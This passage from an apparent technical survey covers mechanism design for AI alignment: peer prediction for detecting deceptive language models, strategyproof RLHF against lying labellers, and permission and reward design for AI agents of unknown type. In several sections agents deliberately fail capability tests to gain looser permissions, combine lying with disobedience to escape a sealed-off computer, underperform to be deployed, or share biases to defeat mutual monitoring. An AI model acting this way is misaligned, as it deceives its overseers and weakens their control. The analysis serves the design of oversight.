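The last assumption fails in the last row of the table. Both reviewers can count lines perfectly, so they always agree about the same file but agree about different files only by chance. They earn 0.50 each, nearly three times the reward for truthful reports. Shnayder and colleagues discuss this problem and cite a proposal to check some reports against the true answer. If the operator checks a tenth of the files and pays 10 for a correct report on those instead of the usual amount, truthful reviewers earn 0.96 and line-counters 0.95. For this to work, the operator must be able to establish whether some of the files are safe.

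A certificate for the multi-task rule can therefore show that a reviewer with a truthful partner can't gain by lying, and that no pair of strategies using only the intended evidence earns a higher reward than truthful reporting. It can't show that the reviewers will choose to be truthful, because a reviewer whose partner always says "safe" earns zero whatever it reports. If reading the code takes any effort, that reviewer's best option is not to read it.

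### Language models as reporters and judges

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without knowing the correct answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its score is log 4, or about 1.39.

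In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. They suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and earns a lower score.

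The results varied widely by subject and model. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on 44 to 81 percent of questions. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A smaller expert was more resistant to this effect.

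The theory behind the method guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone shares the same prior beliefs. If beliefs differ, honesty is still an ε-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone, provided there are enough participants and experts. The required number is

16*C*/ε · log(*C*/ε + *A*/δ),

where *C* measures how strongly answers are related and how much beliefs differ, *A* is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If *C* is 5, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, a question with four possible answers needs about 960 participants and as many experts. For free-form answers of up to about 1,000 characters, the number is roughly 800,000. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the evidence that it worked comes from the results, not the theorem.

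*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses several language models to judge another model's answers and rewards the judges for agreeing with one another. The reward formula gives nothing to a judge that always returns the same verdict. To keep a model close to the desired behaviour, the paper suggests starting with one already fine-tuned to behave that way and limiting how much each training step can change it. Whether such training succeeds would depend partly on how truthful the judges were at the start.

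### When the designer must learn how reports are related

A designer can save money by setting payments just high enough to make truth worthwhile, but this requires accurate knowledge of the agents. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* gives an example where two agents label images as "cat" or "tiger", which are equally common. Looking at an image costs an agent 0.1. If both agents are right 90 percent of the time, the cheapest suitable mechanism pays each agent 5/32 when they agree and charges each 5/32 when they disagree. A truthful agent then earns 0.1 on average, which exactly covers the cost of looking.

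If the agents are actually right only 80 percent of the time, a truthful agent earns about 0.056 and has no reason to look at the image. Raising the payment and the charge to 1 gives agents a reason to look whenever their shared accuracy is above about 66 percent, but it costs much more.

The paper's adaptive mechanism starts with high payments and reduces them as it learns how the agents' reports are related. It first pays agents for matching the true label, which the designer obtains from an outside expert. It then compares agents with one another, adding a safety margin to the payments to allow for estimation errors. Over *T* tasks and *N* agents, the total overpayment grows in proportion to *N*√*T*, up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no adaptive mechanism can do substantially better.

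In 1,000 simulated runs of a million tasks each, truthful reporting always paid more than the alternatives tested. However, the simulated agents were always truthful, so the test did not show how agents would respond to these incentives. The first phase took around 100,000 tasks, each with a true label that cost ten times as much as one agent's observation. The mechanism also assumes that the agents' accuracy stays the same and that they care only about their immediate payment. An agent that planned ahead might misreport to influence the estimates and raise its later payments.

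The guarantee also holds for each agent only while the others are truthful. In the image example, two agents that label everything "cat" always agree, so each earns 5/32 per image without looking at any images, while truthful agents only cover their costs.

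## People whose feedback trains a model

When people label which of two chatbot answers they prefer, an expert can't check the labels, because each one describes the labeller's own preference. A designer can pay an expert to check some of the labels when the question has a correct answer, such as whether an image shows a cat.

Developers use such judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, people first rank a language model's answers. Developers then train a separate reward model to score any answer in line with those rankings, and adjust the language model until it produces higher-scoring answers. The whole procedure is a mechanism:

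- A labeller's type is its preferences about how the model should behave.
- Its report is the set of comparisons it submits.
- The outcome is the trained model's behaviour, called its policy.
- Its gain from lying is how much more it values the policy trained on its false comparisons than the one trained on its true comparisons.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Suppose a developer can set a model's level of humour anywhere from −1 to 1. One of three labellers values each unit of humour at 2, and the other two value it at −1 and −2. The average is −1/3, so a developer who maximises the labellers' average utility sets humour to −1. If the labeller who likes humour claims to value it at 4, the average rises to 1/3 and the developer sets humour to 1. That labeller gains 4 by lying, and the three labellers' total utility falls from 1 to −1.

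A developer who follows the median instead sees −1 in both cases. The labeller who likes humour could not raise the median, whatever they said.

However, the median ignores how strongly people feel. If the values are 5, −1 and −1, the total is highest with humour at 1, but the median sets it to −1.

### How labellers can manipulate standard methods

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose two labellers compare every pair of three answers. One ranks them A, B, C and the other B, A, C, so A and B win three comparisons each. If the labeller who prefers A falsely says that C is better than B, A wins outright.

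*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that newer methods designed for labellers who disagree have the same weakness. One method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, then maximises a cautious estimate of the total. Suppose answer A has half a unit each of detail and warmth, while B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. One labeller values only detail and the other only warmth, both at 1 per unit. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. If the labeller who values detail claims to value warmth at −1 per unit, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. That labeller's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller.

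A labeller who gains very little by lying can cause the others a much larger loss. In an example adapted from the paper, ten labellers each get a utility of 0.099 from policy A and nothing from policy B. An eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a great deal of some feature that nobody values. If the eleventh labeller claims to value that feature as highly as the rules allow, the method chooses B. The liar gains 0.01, and total utility falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

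Exact strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the total value that labellers get from the chosen policy. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite policy, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth just under 1 to each of them. The shared choice gives a total of nearly 10. The impossibility theorems for voting imply that an exactly strategyproof method must follow one labeller, choose between two fixed policies, or draw lots among rules of these kinds. Following one labeller gives a total of about 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case.

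### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem and accepting a small gain from lying. They assume that a labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that the labeller chooses A over B with probability

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)),

where *r* is the reward. A labeller whose reward is higher by 1 for A than for B therefore chooses A about 73 percent of the time. A dishonest labeller answers as if it had different weights.

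Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each labeller, it finds the weights that make that labeller's choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. It draws a confidence region around each estimate, which should contain the weights the labeller used. The region shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
3. It takes one set of weights from each labeller's region and finds the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination produces a set of plausible medians.
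4. It scores each policy by its value under whichever plausible median is worst for that policy.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

This method would be exactly strategyproof if the algorithm knew the labellers' weights exactly, so lying can help a labeller only because the weights are uncertain. Suppose three labellers value humour at −1, 0.1 and 2. The confidence region for the middle labeller's weight may include negative values, in which case the algorithm cautiously sets humour to 0. If that labeller answers as if they loved humour, every plausible median becomes positive and the algorithm raises humour to 1, but the labeller gains only 0.1 from this large lie.

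With probability at least 1 − δ, labeller *i*'s gain from lying is at most

*C* · κᵢ · √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*),

which is of order κᵢ√(*d*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. Here:

- *d* is the number of features.
- *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes.
- *k* is the number of labellers.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails.
- κᵢ measures how well labeller *i*'s comparisons cover the policies the model could adopt. A lower value means better coverage.
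- *C* is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The proof shows that it includes a factor of 2 + e^*R* + e^−*R*, where *R* is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 5 when *R* is 1 and about 150 when *R* is 5.

With 15 features, 100 labellers and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.16 for 1,000 comparisons per labeller and 0.016 for 100,000. The bound is an average over the randomness in the labeller's own choices, but it holds whatever the other labellers report.

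The bound also requires that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. Otherwise, labellers may be able to gain by lying, no matter how many comparisons they make. Suppose answers must be either detailed or brief, and three labellers value detail at 5, 3 and 0, and brevity at 4, 4 and 1, respectively. The medians are 3 for detail and 4 for brevity, so the model gives brief answers. If the first labeller claims that brevity is worth nothing, the median for brevity falls to 1 and the model gives detailed answers. The first labeller gains 1 and the others lose 1 each.

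Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the average labeller's utility falls short of the best possible. The shortfall is of order √(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors, where κ\* measures coverage of the best policy only. The second term is proportional to *k*, so if the number of labellers rises from 10 to 100, each labeller must make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

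The first term relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. The lemma holds for symmetric distributions but not in general. If a third of labellers value humour at 5 and the rest at −1, the average is 1 and the median is −1 however many labellers there are. The algorithm then makes the wrong choice even with unlimited data. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments to show how often this would happen with real labellers.

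### What coverage demands of the data

With a single feature, κ is the highest level of that feature the model could adopt, divided by the typical (root-mean-square) difference in that feature between the two answers in a comparison. For example, if humour can reach 1 and the two answers always differ by 0.5, κ is 2. If they differ by 0.5 in only one comparison in a hundred and are equally humorous in the rest, κ is 20, and the same bound requires 100 times as many comparisons.

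With several features, κᵢ is the largest value of √(*z*ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹*z*) over all policies. Here *z* lists a policy's average feature levels, and the matrix Σᵢ summarises how the paired answers differed in labeller *i*'s comparisons. If the paired answers never differed in some feature that the model could vary, κᵢ has no finite value.

Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually need good coverage only of the best policy. This guarantee needs good coverage of every policy, because a dishonest labeller might steer training towards any of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a weaker guarantee, under which telling the truth is approximately a labeller's best response when the others are truthful, needs coverage only of the policy that truthful reports produce.

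Labellers can't affect κ through their answers, because it depends only on which comparisons they receive. A certifier can compute Σ from the training records, but only for the features the developer has listed. The certifier must also know which prompts users will send and search every policy that training could produce. A language model may change in ways that no list of features captures, such as a new tendency to flatter the user. The calculated κ could then be small even though the comparisons never tested that tendency.

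### Voting on answers instead of features

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) aggregates votes on whole answers instead of weights on features. Labellers vote between two answers to each prompt, and the winner can be chosen by majority rule or by the vote of a randomly drawn labeller. Both rules are strategyproof because a labeller's total utility is an average over prompts, and voting for the less preferred answer to one prompt can't improve the result for another. In the example of detailed and brief answers, the majority would choose brief answers, and the labeller who prefers detail could not change the result.

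They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, gives each labeller the same expected utility as a system that answers each prompt by drawing a random labeller and following that person's choice. This result requires prompts to have the same distribution in training and in use. The equivalence makes RLHF strategyproof in the limit where labellers always choose the answer they prefer. Real labellers are less consistent, so they can benefit from exaggerating. Someone who would honestly choose A 60 percent of the time can gain influence by choosing it every time.

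Like the median, these rules ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when a labeller is chosen at random, this can waste nearly all of the achievable utility. But they found only limited losses when they fitted preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model answers. Some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data would have been worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. These calculations treat the recorded choices as truthful, so they don't test whether anyone would lie.

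### Paying for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of one model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a score for every possible answer. The provider trains the model to maximise the total reported value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating. Sun and colleagues therefore add VCG payments, extended to account for the penalty.

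This makes the mechanism strategyproof if the provider uses the reported scores exactly. If errors change each score by up to ε, a group of *w* people can gain at most 2*w*ε by lying about its scores. For a group of seven and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.14.

Sun and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, ten people were divided 3–7, 5–5 or 7–3 between a group that wanted harmless answers and a group that wanted humour. Groups could overstate their size or distort their scores to oppose the other group's preferences. Both lies improved the model for the group that lied, but the payments removed the benefit, and reporting truthfully was best in every case tested. The experiment covered only these two kinds of lie and a limited set of blended models.

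Exact payments require an extra training run for each group. Using saved intermediate models avoids these runs but does not guarantee truthfulness. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the provider may have to pay some groups.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction that requires no retraining. A language model writes several candidate replies to a user's question, and advertisers report how much each reply is worth to them. The auction then draws one reply at random, favouring those with a high total value and those that an ordinary model, without advertising, would be likely to give.

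Suppose two replies are equally likely and the only advertiser values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0. With the auction's balancing parameter at 1, a truthful report gives A a 73 percent chance. The advertiser pays 0.11 on average and makes an expected profit of 0.62. If it claims that A is worth 3, A's chance rises to 95 percent, but the average payment rises to 0.50 and the expected profit falls to 0.45.

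Unlike VCG, MOSAIC is strategyproof for any set of candidates, even a poor one. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers, 20 candidates were almost enough to match the estimated quality of an ideally trained model. To get relevant candidates, the platform gives the writing model a description supplied by each advertiser. The proof doesn't cover advertisers who lie in these descriptions, and it doesn't treat the user as a participant. The only protection for the user's interests is the preference for replies that an ordinary model would give.

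### What labellers know and what they see

All these guarantees assume that people have settled preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions about values. When the researchers removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

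Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. The original choices may still have reflected real preferences, but people who defend the opposite choice a moment later probably don't hold those preferences firmly.

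The Pessimistic Median of MLEs can't distinguish a labeller with no opinion from one with a weak opinion. If two labellers value humour at 2 and −1 and a third answers at random, the third labeller's estimate is near zero and becomes the median. The algorithm then usually sets humour to 0, which neither of the other two wants. Removing inconsistent labellers would help here, but it would also favour a liar who always follows the same false rule over an honest person who is unsure.

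Participants may also never see the outcome they influenced. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, rely on customers to reveal it. Labellers state the probability that one answer is better, and the system later observes which answer customers prefer. It then reduces each labeller's weight in proportion to the squared error of their estimate, so labellers who want to maximise their weight do best by reporting truthfully. Hao and Duan tested the method only on simulated preferences. They also show that taking the median of the reports does not ensure truthfulness when labellers want the system to use their own report. In equilibrium, these labellers all report the same number, which may be unrelated to their preferences.

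| Design | What participants must know about their interests | Who sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | How much they value each feature | Labellers need not see it |
| Voting on each prompt | Which answer they prefer | Labellers need not see it |
| Payments for fine-tuning | The value of every possible answer, in money | Groups use the model after reporting |
| MOSAIC | The value of each candidate reply, in money | Advertisers or their models assess the candidates before the draw |
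| Reweighting labellers | The probability that customers will prefer an answer | The operator learns customers' preferences |

Contractors who label answers for a wage may never use the finished model, and they may care more about finishing quickly than about influencing it. Of these designs, only Hao and Duan's rewards effort, and only if labellers value influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect society's preferences, a problem that truthful labels would not solve.

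Developers may not notice false labels either. Wu trained reward models on data with a random share of the labels reversed. Reversing 10 percent reduced a standard measure of accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed for the smaller of two models, and about 33 percent for the larger. Reversing labels on close calls, where people are least sure of their preferences, did much more damage than reversing the same number on clear cases.

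## AI agents with unknown preferences and capabilities

An AI agent that lies to a mechanism may go on to run code, move money or open a network connection, whereas a labeller who lies about a chatbot's answers can only distort the model that developers train on those labels. The mechanism's designer may also not know what the agent wants, knows or can do. This makes it hard to establish the safety argument's second premise, that the types and utilities in the designer's model are the participants' real ones. Bergemann and colleagues treat all these unknowns as parts of the agent's type and work out what a designer can still achieve.

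### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In a framework from September 2026, an agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the situation and the quality of the information it will get while working. For example, only an agent that repairs software knows whether it can rewrite a whole module, how much it cares about finishing quickly, and how well it can locate a fault from the logs.

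A report is any behaviour before deployment that the operator uses to set rewards or permissions, such as test performance, interview answers or conduct during a trial period. Doing badly in a test on purpose is therefore a misreport. The framework assumes that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one, so only a strong agent can pass a hard test. Preferences can't be proved this way, so an agent with bad aims can claim to have good ones.

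The assumption is reasonable for a well-designed test, but an agent that saw the answers in training, or can consult a stronger model, might pass a test of an ability it lacks.

### Honesty plus obedience

After the agent reports its type, the operator sets its rewards and permissions and recommends a plan for responding to each thing the agent might learn. The agent then learns something privately and acts. A truthful mechanism must therefore give the agent reason both to report its type honestly and to follow the plan.

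Checking honesty and obedience separately is not enough. Suppose an operator gives low-capability agents open network access, because they can do little harm with it, and confines high-capability agents to a sealed-off computer. The table gives the utility of a high-capability agent.

| | Follows the plan | Ignores the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports high capability | 2 | 0 |
| Reports low capability | 1 | 5 |

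Lying alone lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and disobeying alone lowers it by 2, but doing both raises it by 3. An inspector who assumed that a lying agent would still follow its plan would certify that the agent can gain nothing by lying.

Bergemann and colleagues extend the revelation principle to this setting, and the earlier proof carries over with two additions. First, the new mechanism also recommends the actions that an agent of the reported type would have taken under the old rules. Second, an agent that can pass for another type must have been able to send every message that type could send under the old rules, so any profitable combination of lying and disobedience was already available there. Honest and obedient behaviour is again only one of the possible equilibria.

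### What rewards can and cannot achieve

Some behaviour cannot be induced by any rewards. Suppose an operator deals with two types of agent, X and Y, and wants X to release its code directly and Y to send its code for review. Their utilities before any reward are as follows.

| | Releases directly | Sends for review |
|---|---|---|
| Type X | 6 | 4 |
| Type Y | 8 | 1 |

To stop Y from claiming to be X, the operator must pay at least 7 more for a report of Y than for a report of X. To stop X from claiming to be Y, it must pay at most 2 more, so no reward satisfies both conditions.

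A quicker test is to add up the gains around the loop. X loses 2 by posing as Y, and Y gains 7 by posing as X, for a total of 5. Rewards can't change this total, because any extra reward one type gets by switching reports equals the reward the other loses by switching. A designer can prevent the lies with rewards only if the total is zero or less around every such loop, however many types it includes. Economists call this condition cyclical monotonicity.

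Bergemann and colleagues need a nested version of the test because the agent also acts on private information after reporting. The inner test checks whether the agent would gain in total by swapping what it does after one discovery with what it does after another. The outer test then covers loops of types, and values each lie at the best payoff the agent could get after telling it, including by disobeying. Together, the tests identify exactly which behaviour an operator can produce with rewards that depend on the report and the action but not on the unobserved situation.

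When agents can't fake capability, the operator can break loops in which they pose as one another. If X is more capable and Y can't pass X's test, Y can't pose as X. The operator can then forbid direct release to any agent that reports as Y and pay nothing extra. X still tells the truth, because it gets 6 by doing so and only 4 by posing as Y.

With finitely many types and actions, a standard computation can quickly determine whether any rewards would support a given policy, though finding the best policy is harder. The operator must know all four numbers in the table, but not which type it faces. For an AI agent, those numbers may be the hardest thing to find out.

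### Setting permissions from a capability test

Developers often use capability tests to decide what a model may do. Bergemann and colleagues model this with an agent that chooses an amount between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on a repair. Only the agent sees the right amount, which is uniformly distributed. The operator's loss is the squared error. An agent with bias *b* wants to spend *b* more than the right amount, and its capability is the most it can spend. The operator can only set a cap on spending.

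A lower cap prevents some overspending but also blocks large amounts when the repair needs them. If the operator knew the agent's bias *b*, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − *b* and the agent's capability. The table applies this to a weaker agent that can manage up to 0.8 and a stronger one that can manage up to 1.

| | Weaker agent's bias | Stronger agent's bias | Best cap for weaker agent | Best cap for stronger agent |
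|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bias rises with capability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If more capable agents are less biased, the operator does as well as if it knew each agent's type. The stronger agent has no incentive to fail the test, because failing would lower its cap from 0.9 to 0.6. The weaker agent would prefer the higher cap but can't pass the test.

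If more capable agents are more biased, the stronger agent would deliberately fail the test to raise its cap from 0.6 to 0.8. The operator therefore can't give a stronger agent a tighter cap than a weaker one, so testing doesn't help and the best policy is one cap for all agents. If the two agents are equally common, that cap is about 0.71. The operator's average loss is then 0.047, compared with 0.064 without a cap and 0.042 if the operator knew each agent's type. In this example, a single cap provides most of the benefit without requiring the agent to reveal anything.

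The result covers only caps, squared losses and a bias that is a known function of capability. The last condition is demanding, since a developer who knew that function would already know how misaligned a model of each capability was. If the operator sets caps of 0.6 and 0.9 because it believes that bias falls with capability, when in fact it rises, its average loss is 0.064, about the same as with no cap.

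Asking agents about their bias also doesn't help if they differ only in bias, because any of them can claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if the biases aren't too large, no menu of permissions does better than a single cap of 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If biases of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely, the cap is again 0.71.

### Using agents to discipline one another

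With several agents, an operator can use each agent's beliefs about the others. Bergemann and colleagues apply peer prediction, described earlier, to an agent's report of its own type. They score the report by how well the beliefs associated with that type predict the other agents' reports. The reward also subtracts whatever the agent would gain from the outcome, so the agent has a stake only in the score. The operator forbids any action outside the plan.

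In their example, two agents each privately see a signal, High or Low. Half the time both see High, and the operator wants both to act. Otherwise one sees High and the other Low, and the operator wants neither to act. The agents always prefer to act. An agent that sees High assigns probability 2/3 to the other having seen High, while an agent that sees Low is certain the other has seen High. Under a quadratic score, an agent with either signal earns 2/9 more on average by telling the truth than by lying, and the operator gets the right result every time.

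The operator can't count on that equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for one agent to always report High and the other to always report Low, because switching alone would lower the first agent's score from 1/9 to −1 and the second's from 1 to 7/9. In this equilibrium the agents never act, which is right only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

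In general, with finitely many types, large enough scores can support any behaviour the agents are capable of. But this requires each type to have different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer to know those beliefs. An agent that wants to help its user and one that only wants to appear helpful may have the same beliefs about other agents, in which case no peer score could separate them.

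The designer must also be able to raise rewards without limit. Suppose two types' estimates of the chance that another agent is High differ by only one percentage point, and an agent could gain 1 by lying, not counting the score. The designer would then have to multiply the quadratic score by 5,000. Rewards that large are expensive if they are paid in money, though they may cost nothing if they are numbers in a training run.

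Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, shows that when types vary continuously, there may be no finite multiple of the score that makes exact truthfulness optimal. A lie of size *h* may gain an agent an amount proportional to *h*, while a smooth quadratic score penalises it by an amount proportional to *h*², so the gain exceeds the penalty for small enough lies. The mechanism can still be approximately truthful. If the gain is 0.1*h* and the penalty is 10*h*², the best lie has size 0.005 and a net gain of only 0.00025. Multiplying the score by ten cuts that net gain to a tenth.

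**Coupled rewards.** An operator can also make one agent's reward depend on another's action. Suppose two agents both know the right amount to spend, but one wants to spend 0.4 too much and the other 0.4 too little. If the operator fines each of them 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices, one spends 0.04 too much and the other 0.04 too little. Their combined squared error falls from 0.32 to 0.0032, and a larger fine would reduce it further.

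The general version requires the agents' biases to lie on a known curve where one bias falls as the other rises, so that the gap between their choices reveals both. Bergemann and colleagues describe the case without such a curve as an open problem. In the example, if both agents want to spend 0.4 too much, they agree, pay no fine and overspend by that amount. Agents built on the same model could easily share such a bias.

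### Types that change over time

Tian extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues from a single round of reporting and action to many rounds. An agent's preferences and abilities may change between rounds, partly as a result of what it does. The operator may see only the outcome of an action, not the action itself, so it can't always forbid or reward the action directly. Tian also separates what an agent can do from what the operator authorises it to do, and lets the operator adjust that authorisation as it learns more.

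The revelation principle still holds, but honesty and obedience must now be at least as good for the agent as any plan that spans several rounds. An agent might accept a loss in one round to get looser permissions in a later one. A certificate that covers only one round leaves out that future benefit, as it does any other stake outside the mechanism.

Tian applies this to a test whose score affects later deployment. Suppose an agent could score 0.8, dislikes underperforming, and values deployment at 0.5. Each extra 0.1 on its published score lowers its chance of deployment by 4 percentage points. If the developer always publishes the score, the agent's best choice is to score 0.6. If the developer publishes it half the time, the agent scores 0.7, and if the score has no effect on deployment, it scores 0.8. The test measures performance perfectly in all three cases, but the agent performs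 differently depending on how the result is used.

Knowing the agent's preferences would solve part of the problem, because the developer could add the missing 0.2 to the published score. Without that knowledge, the developer can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak agent or from a strong one that badly wants to be deployed.

Another application gives a reason to loosen permissions in stages. An agent that values control over a task highly could understate that value to pay less for control. To discourage this, the operator gives agents that first report low values less control than it otherwise would. The initial report becomes a poorer guide to the agent's later type, so the part of the restriction based on that report shrinks by a constant factor each round. Total control need not rise steadily, however, because the agent's type changes and the operator may have trouble enforcing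 its plan.

These results assume that everyone knows the probabilities with which types change. A developer who retrains a model may not know how its preferences will change, and would need a new analysis if the old probabilities no longer applied.

### Whether a language model has a type

A type has to include definite preferences, and it is not obvious that a language model has any. Bergemann and colleagues offer three interpretations. Preferences may be whatever training has reinforced. They may be just a compact description of consistent choices, as economists often assume of people. Or they may be a standard that agents will approach because inconsistent agents lose money in competitive markets. Bergemann and colleagues support the second interpretation with research in which GPT models often passed economists' tests of consistent choice, and other research in which a utility function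 fitted larger models' choices between pairs of options better than it fitted smaller models' choices.

An AI agent that chooses consistently under one prompt may have different preferences under another. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt used.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, presents a theorem that the VCG mechanism fails for language-model agents because the same model can prefer A to B under one prompt and B to A under another. According to the thesis, an agent can then profit by reporting the preferences it would have had under the other prompt.

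An example shows why this is wrong. Suppose an agent and a person are choosing between A and B. The agent values A at 3 and B at 2 under its actual prompt, but would value A at 0 and B at 5 under another prompt. The person values A at 2 and B at 0.

- If the agent reports truthfully, A has the higher total. The person gets their favourite, so the agent pays nothing and its utility is 3.
- If the agent reports the other prompt's values, B has the higher total. The agent pays 2 for the person's loss, and its utility is 2 − 2 = 0.

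The lie leaves the agent 3 worse off. Guo's proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment, so the agent receives 2 for the person's loss instead of paying 2, and ends up with 4. This rule would reward people for lying too. With the correct payment, VCG is strategyproof for whatever values the agent has when it reports, and the theorem fails.

The weak point is the model of the agent, because the modeller has to decide which prompt's values are the true ones. This is often easy. If one user tells a shopping agent to save money and another tells it to save time, the two prompts give the agent different types because the users want different things. In Guo's example, an assistant interprets financial rules for a bank, its regulator and its auditors. Its answers could differ for the same reason, and a designer could treat each combination of AI model and prompt as a separate participant.

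An agent's type is harder to identify when irrelevant changes in wording alter its values. Suppose an agent values an item at 0.6 under one wording of its instructions and at 0.8 under another that means the same. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is optimal whichever value is real, but the auction's rules don't determine which one is. If the rival's bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a bid of 0.8 is optimal if the real value is 0.8, but lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.02 if the real value is 0.6.

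Other participants may also be able to change an agent's prompt. If a buying agent reads a seller's message, the seller can influence the agent's type, which is fixed in the definition of strategyproofness. A certificate for such agents would have to specify the prompt, who can add to it, and whether the agent will have the same prompt when it judges the outcome as when it reported its type.

Guo recommends obviously strategyproof mechanisms, in which, at any point where an agent might first deviate, the worst result of continuing truthfully is at least as good as the best result of deviating. If a typical change of prompt shifts the agent's values by a twentieth of the smallest difference between those two results, Guo shows that the chance of a reversal over ten decisions is at most 2.5 percent. The bound requires a limit on how far prompts can shift the agent's values, so it does not hold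 against someone who can write any prompt.

Developers can also control what an agent carries over from one task to the next. Bergemann and Morris are studying this "memory design" as part of a project on mechanism and information design for AI alignment and control, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

### The agent's interests and its user's

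Even if an agent's preferences are stable, they may differ from its user's. The mechanism receives the agent's report, so a certificate that treats the agent as the participant does not establish whether that report serves the user.

Suppose a user values an item at $100, but training has rewarded the user's agent for completing purchases, and it acts as though every item were worth 20 percent more than the user says. In a second-price auction, the agent bids its own valuation of $120. If the highest rival bid is $110, the user pays $110 for something worth $100. A user who understood the agent would report a value of about $83 so that it bid $100. The auction and agent together therefore reward the user for lying, even though the auction alone gives the agent no reason to misreport its own valuation.

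An agent can also make truthfulness the user's best strategy in an auction that rewards false bids. Suppose two bidders with uniformly distributed values compete in a first-price auction, and the rival bids half its value. If the agent bids half of whatever value its user states, the user does best by stating the true value. A designer who wants to protect users therefore has to calculate the gain from lying for the user and the agent together, and repeat the calculation when either the auction or the agent changes.

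VCG mechanisms, such as the second-price auction, use payments to deter lies, so they are truthful only for participants that care about what they pay. An AI agent usually spends its user's money, and one that cares about winning but not about the user's bank balance will bid as much as its spending limit allows.

A user who appoints another AI system to supervise the agent adds a third set of interests. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that can observe a more capable agent's bias and choose the agent's rewards. If the monitor can choose any rewards it likes, it steers the agent towards what the monitor wants. For example, if the monitor wants to spend 0.1 more than the right amount, the agent overspends by 0.1, whatever the agent's own bias.

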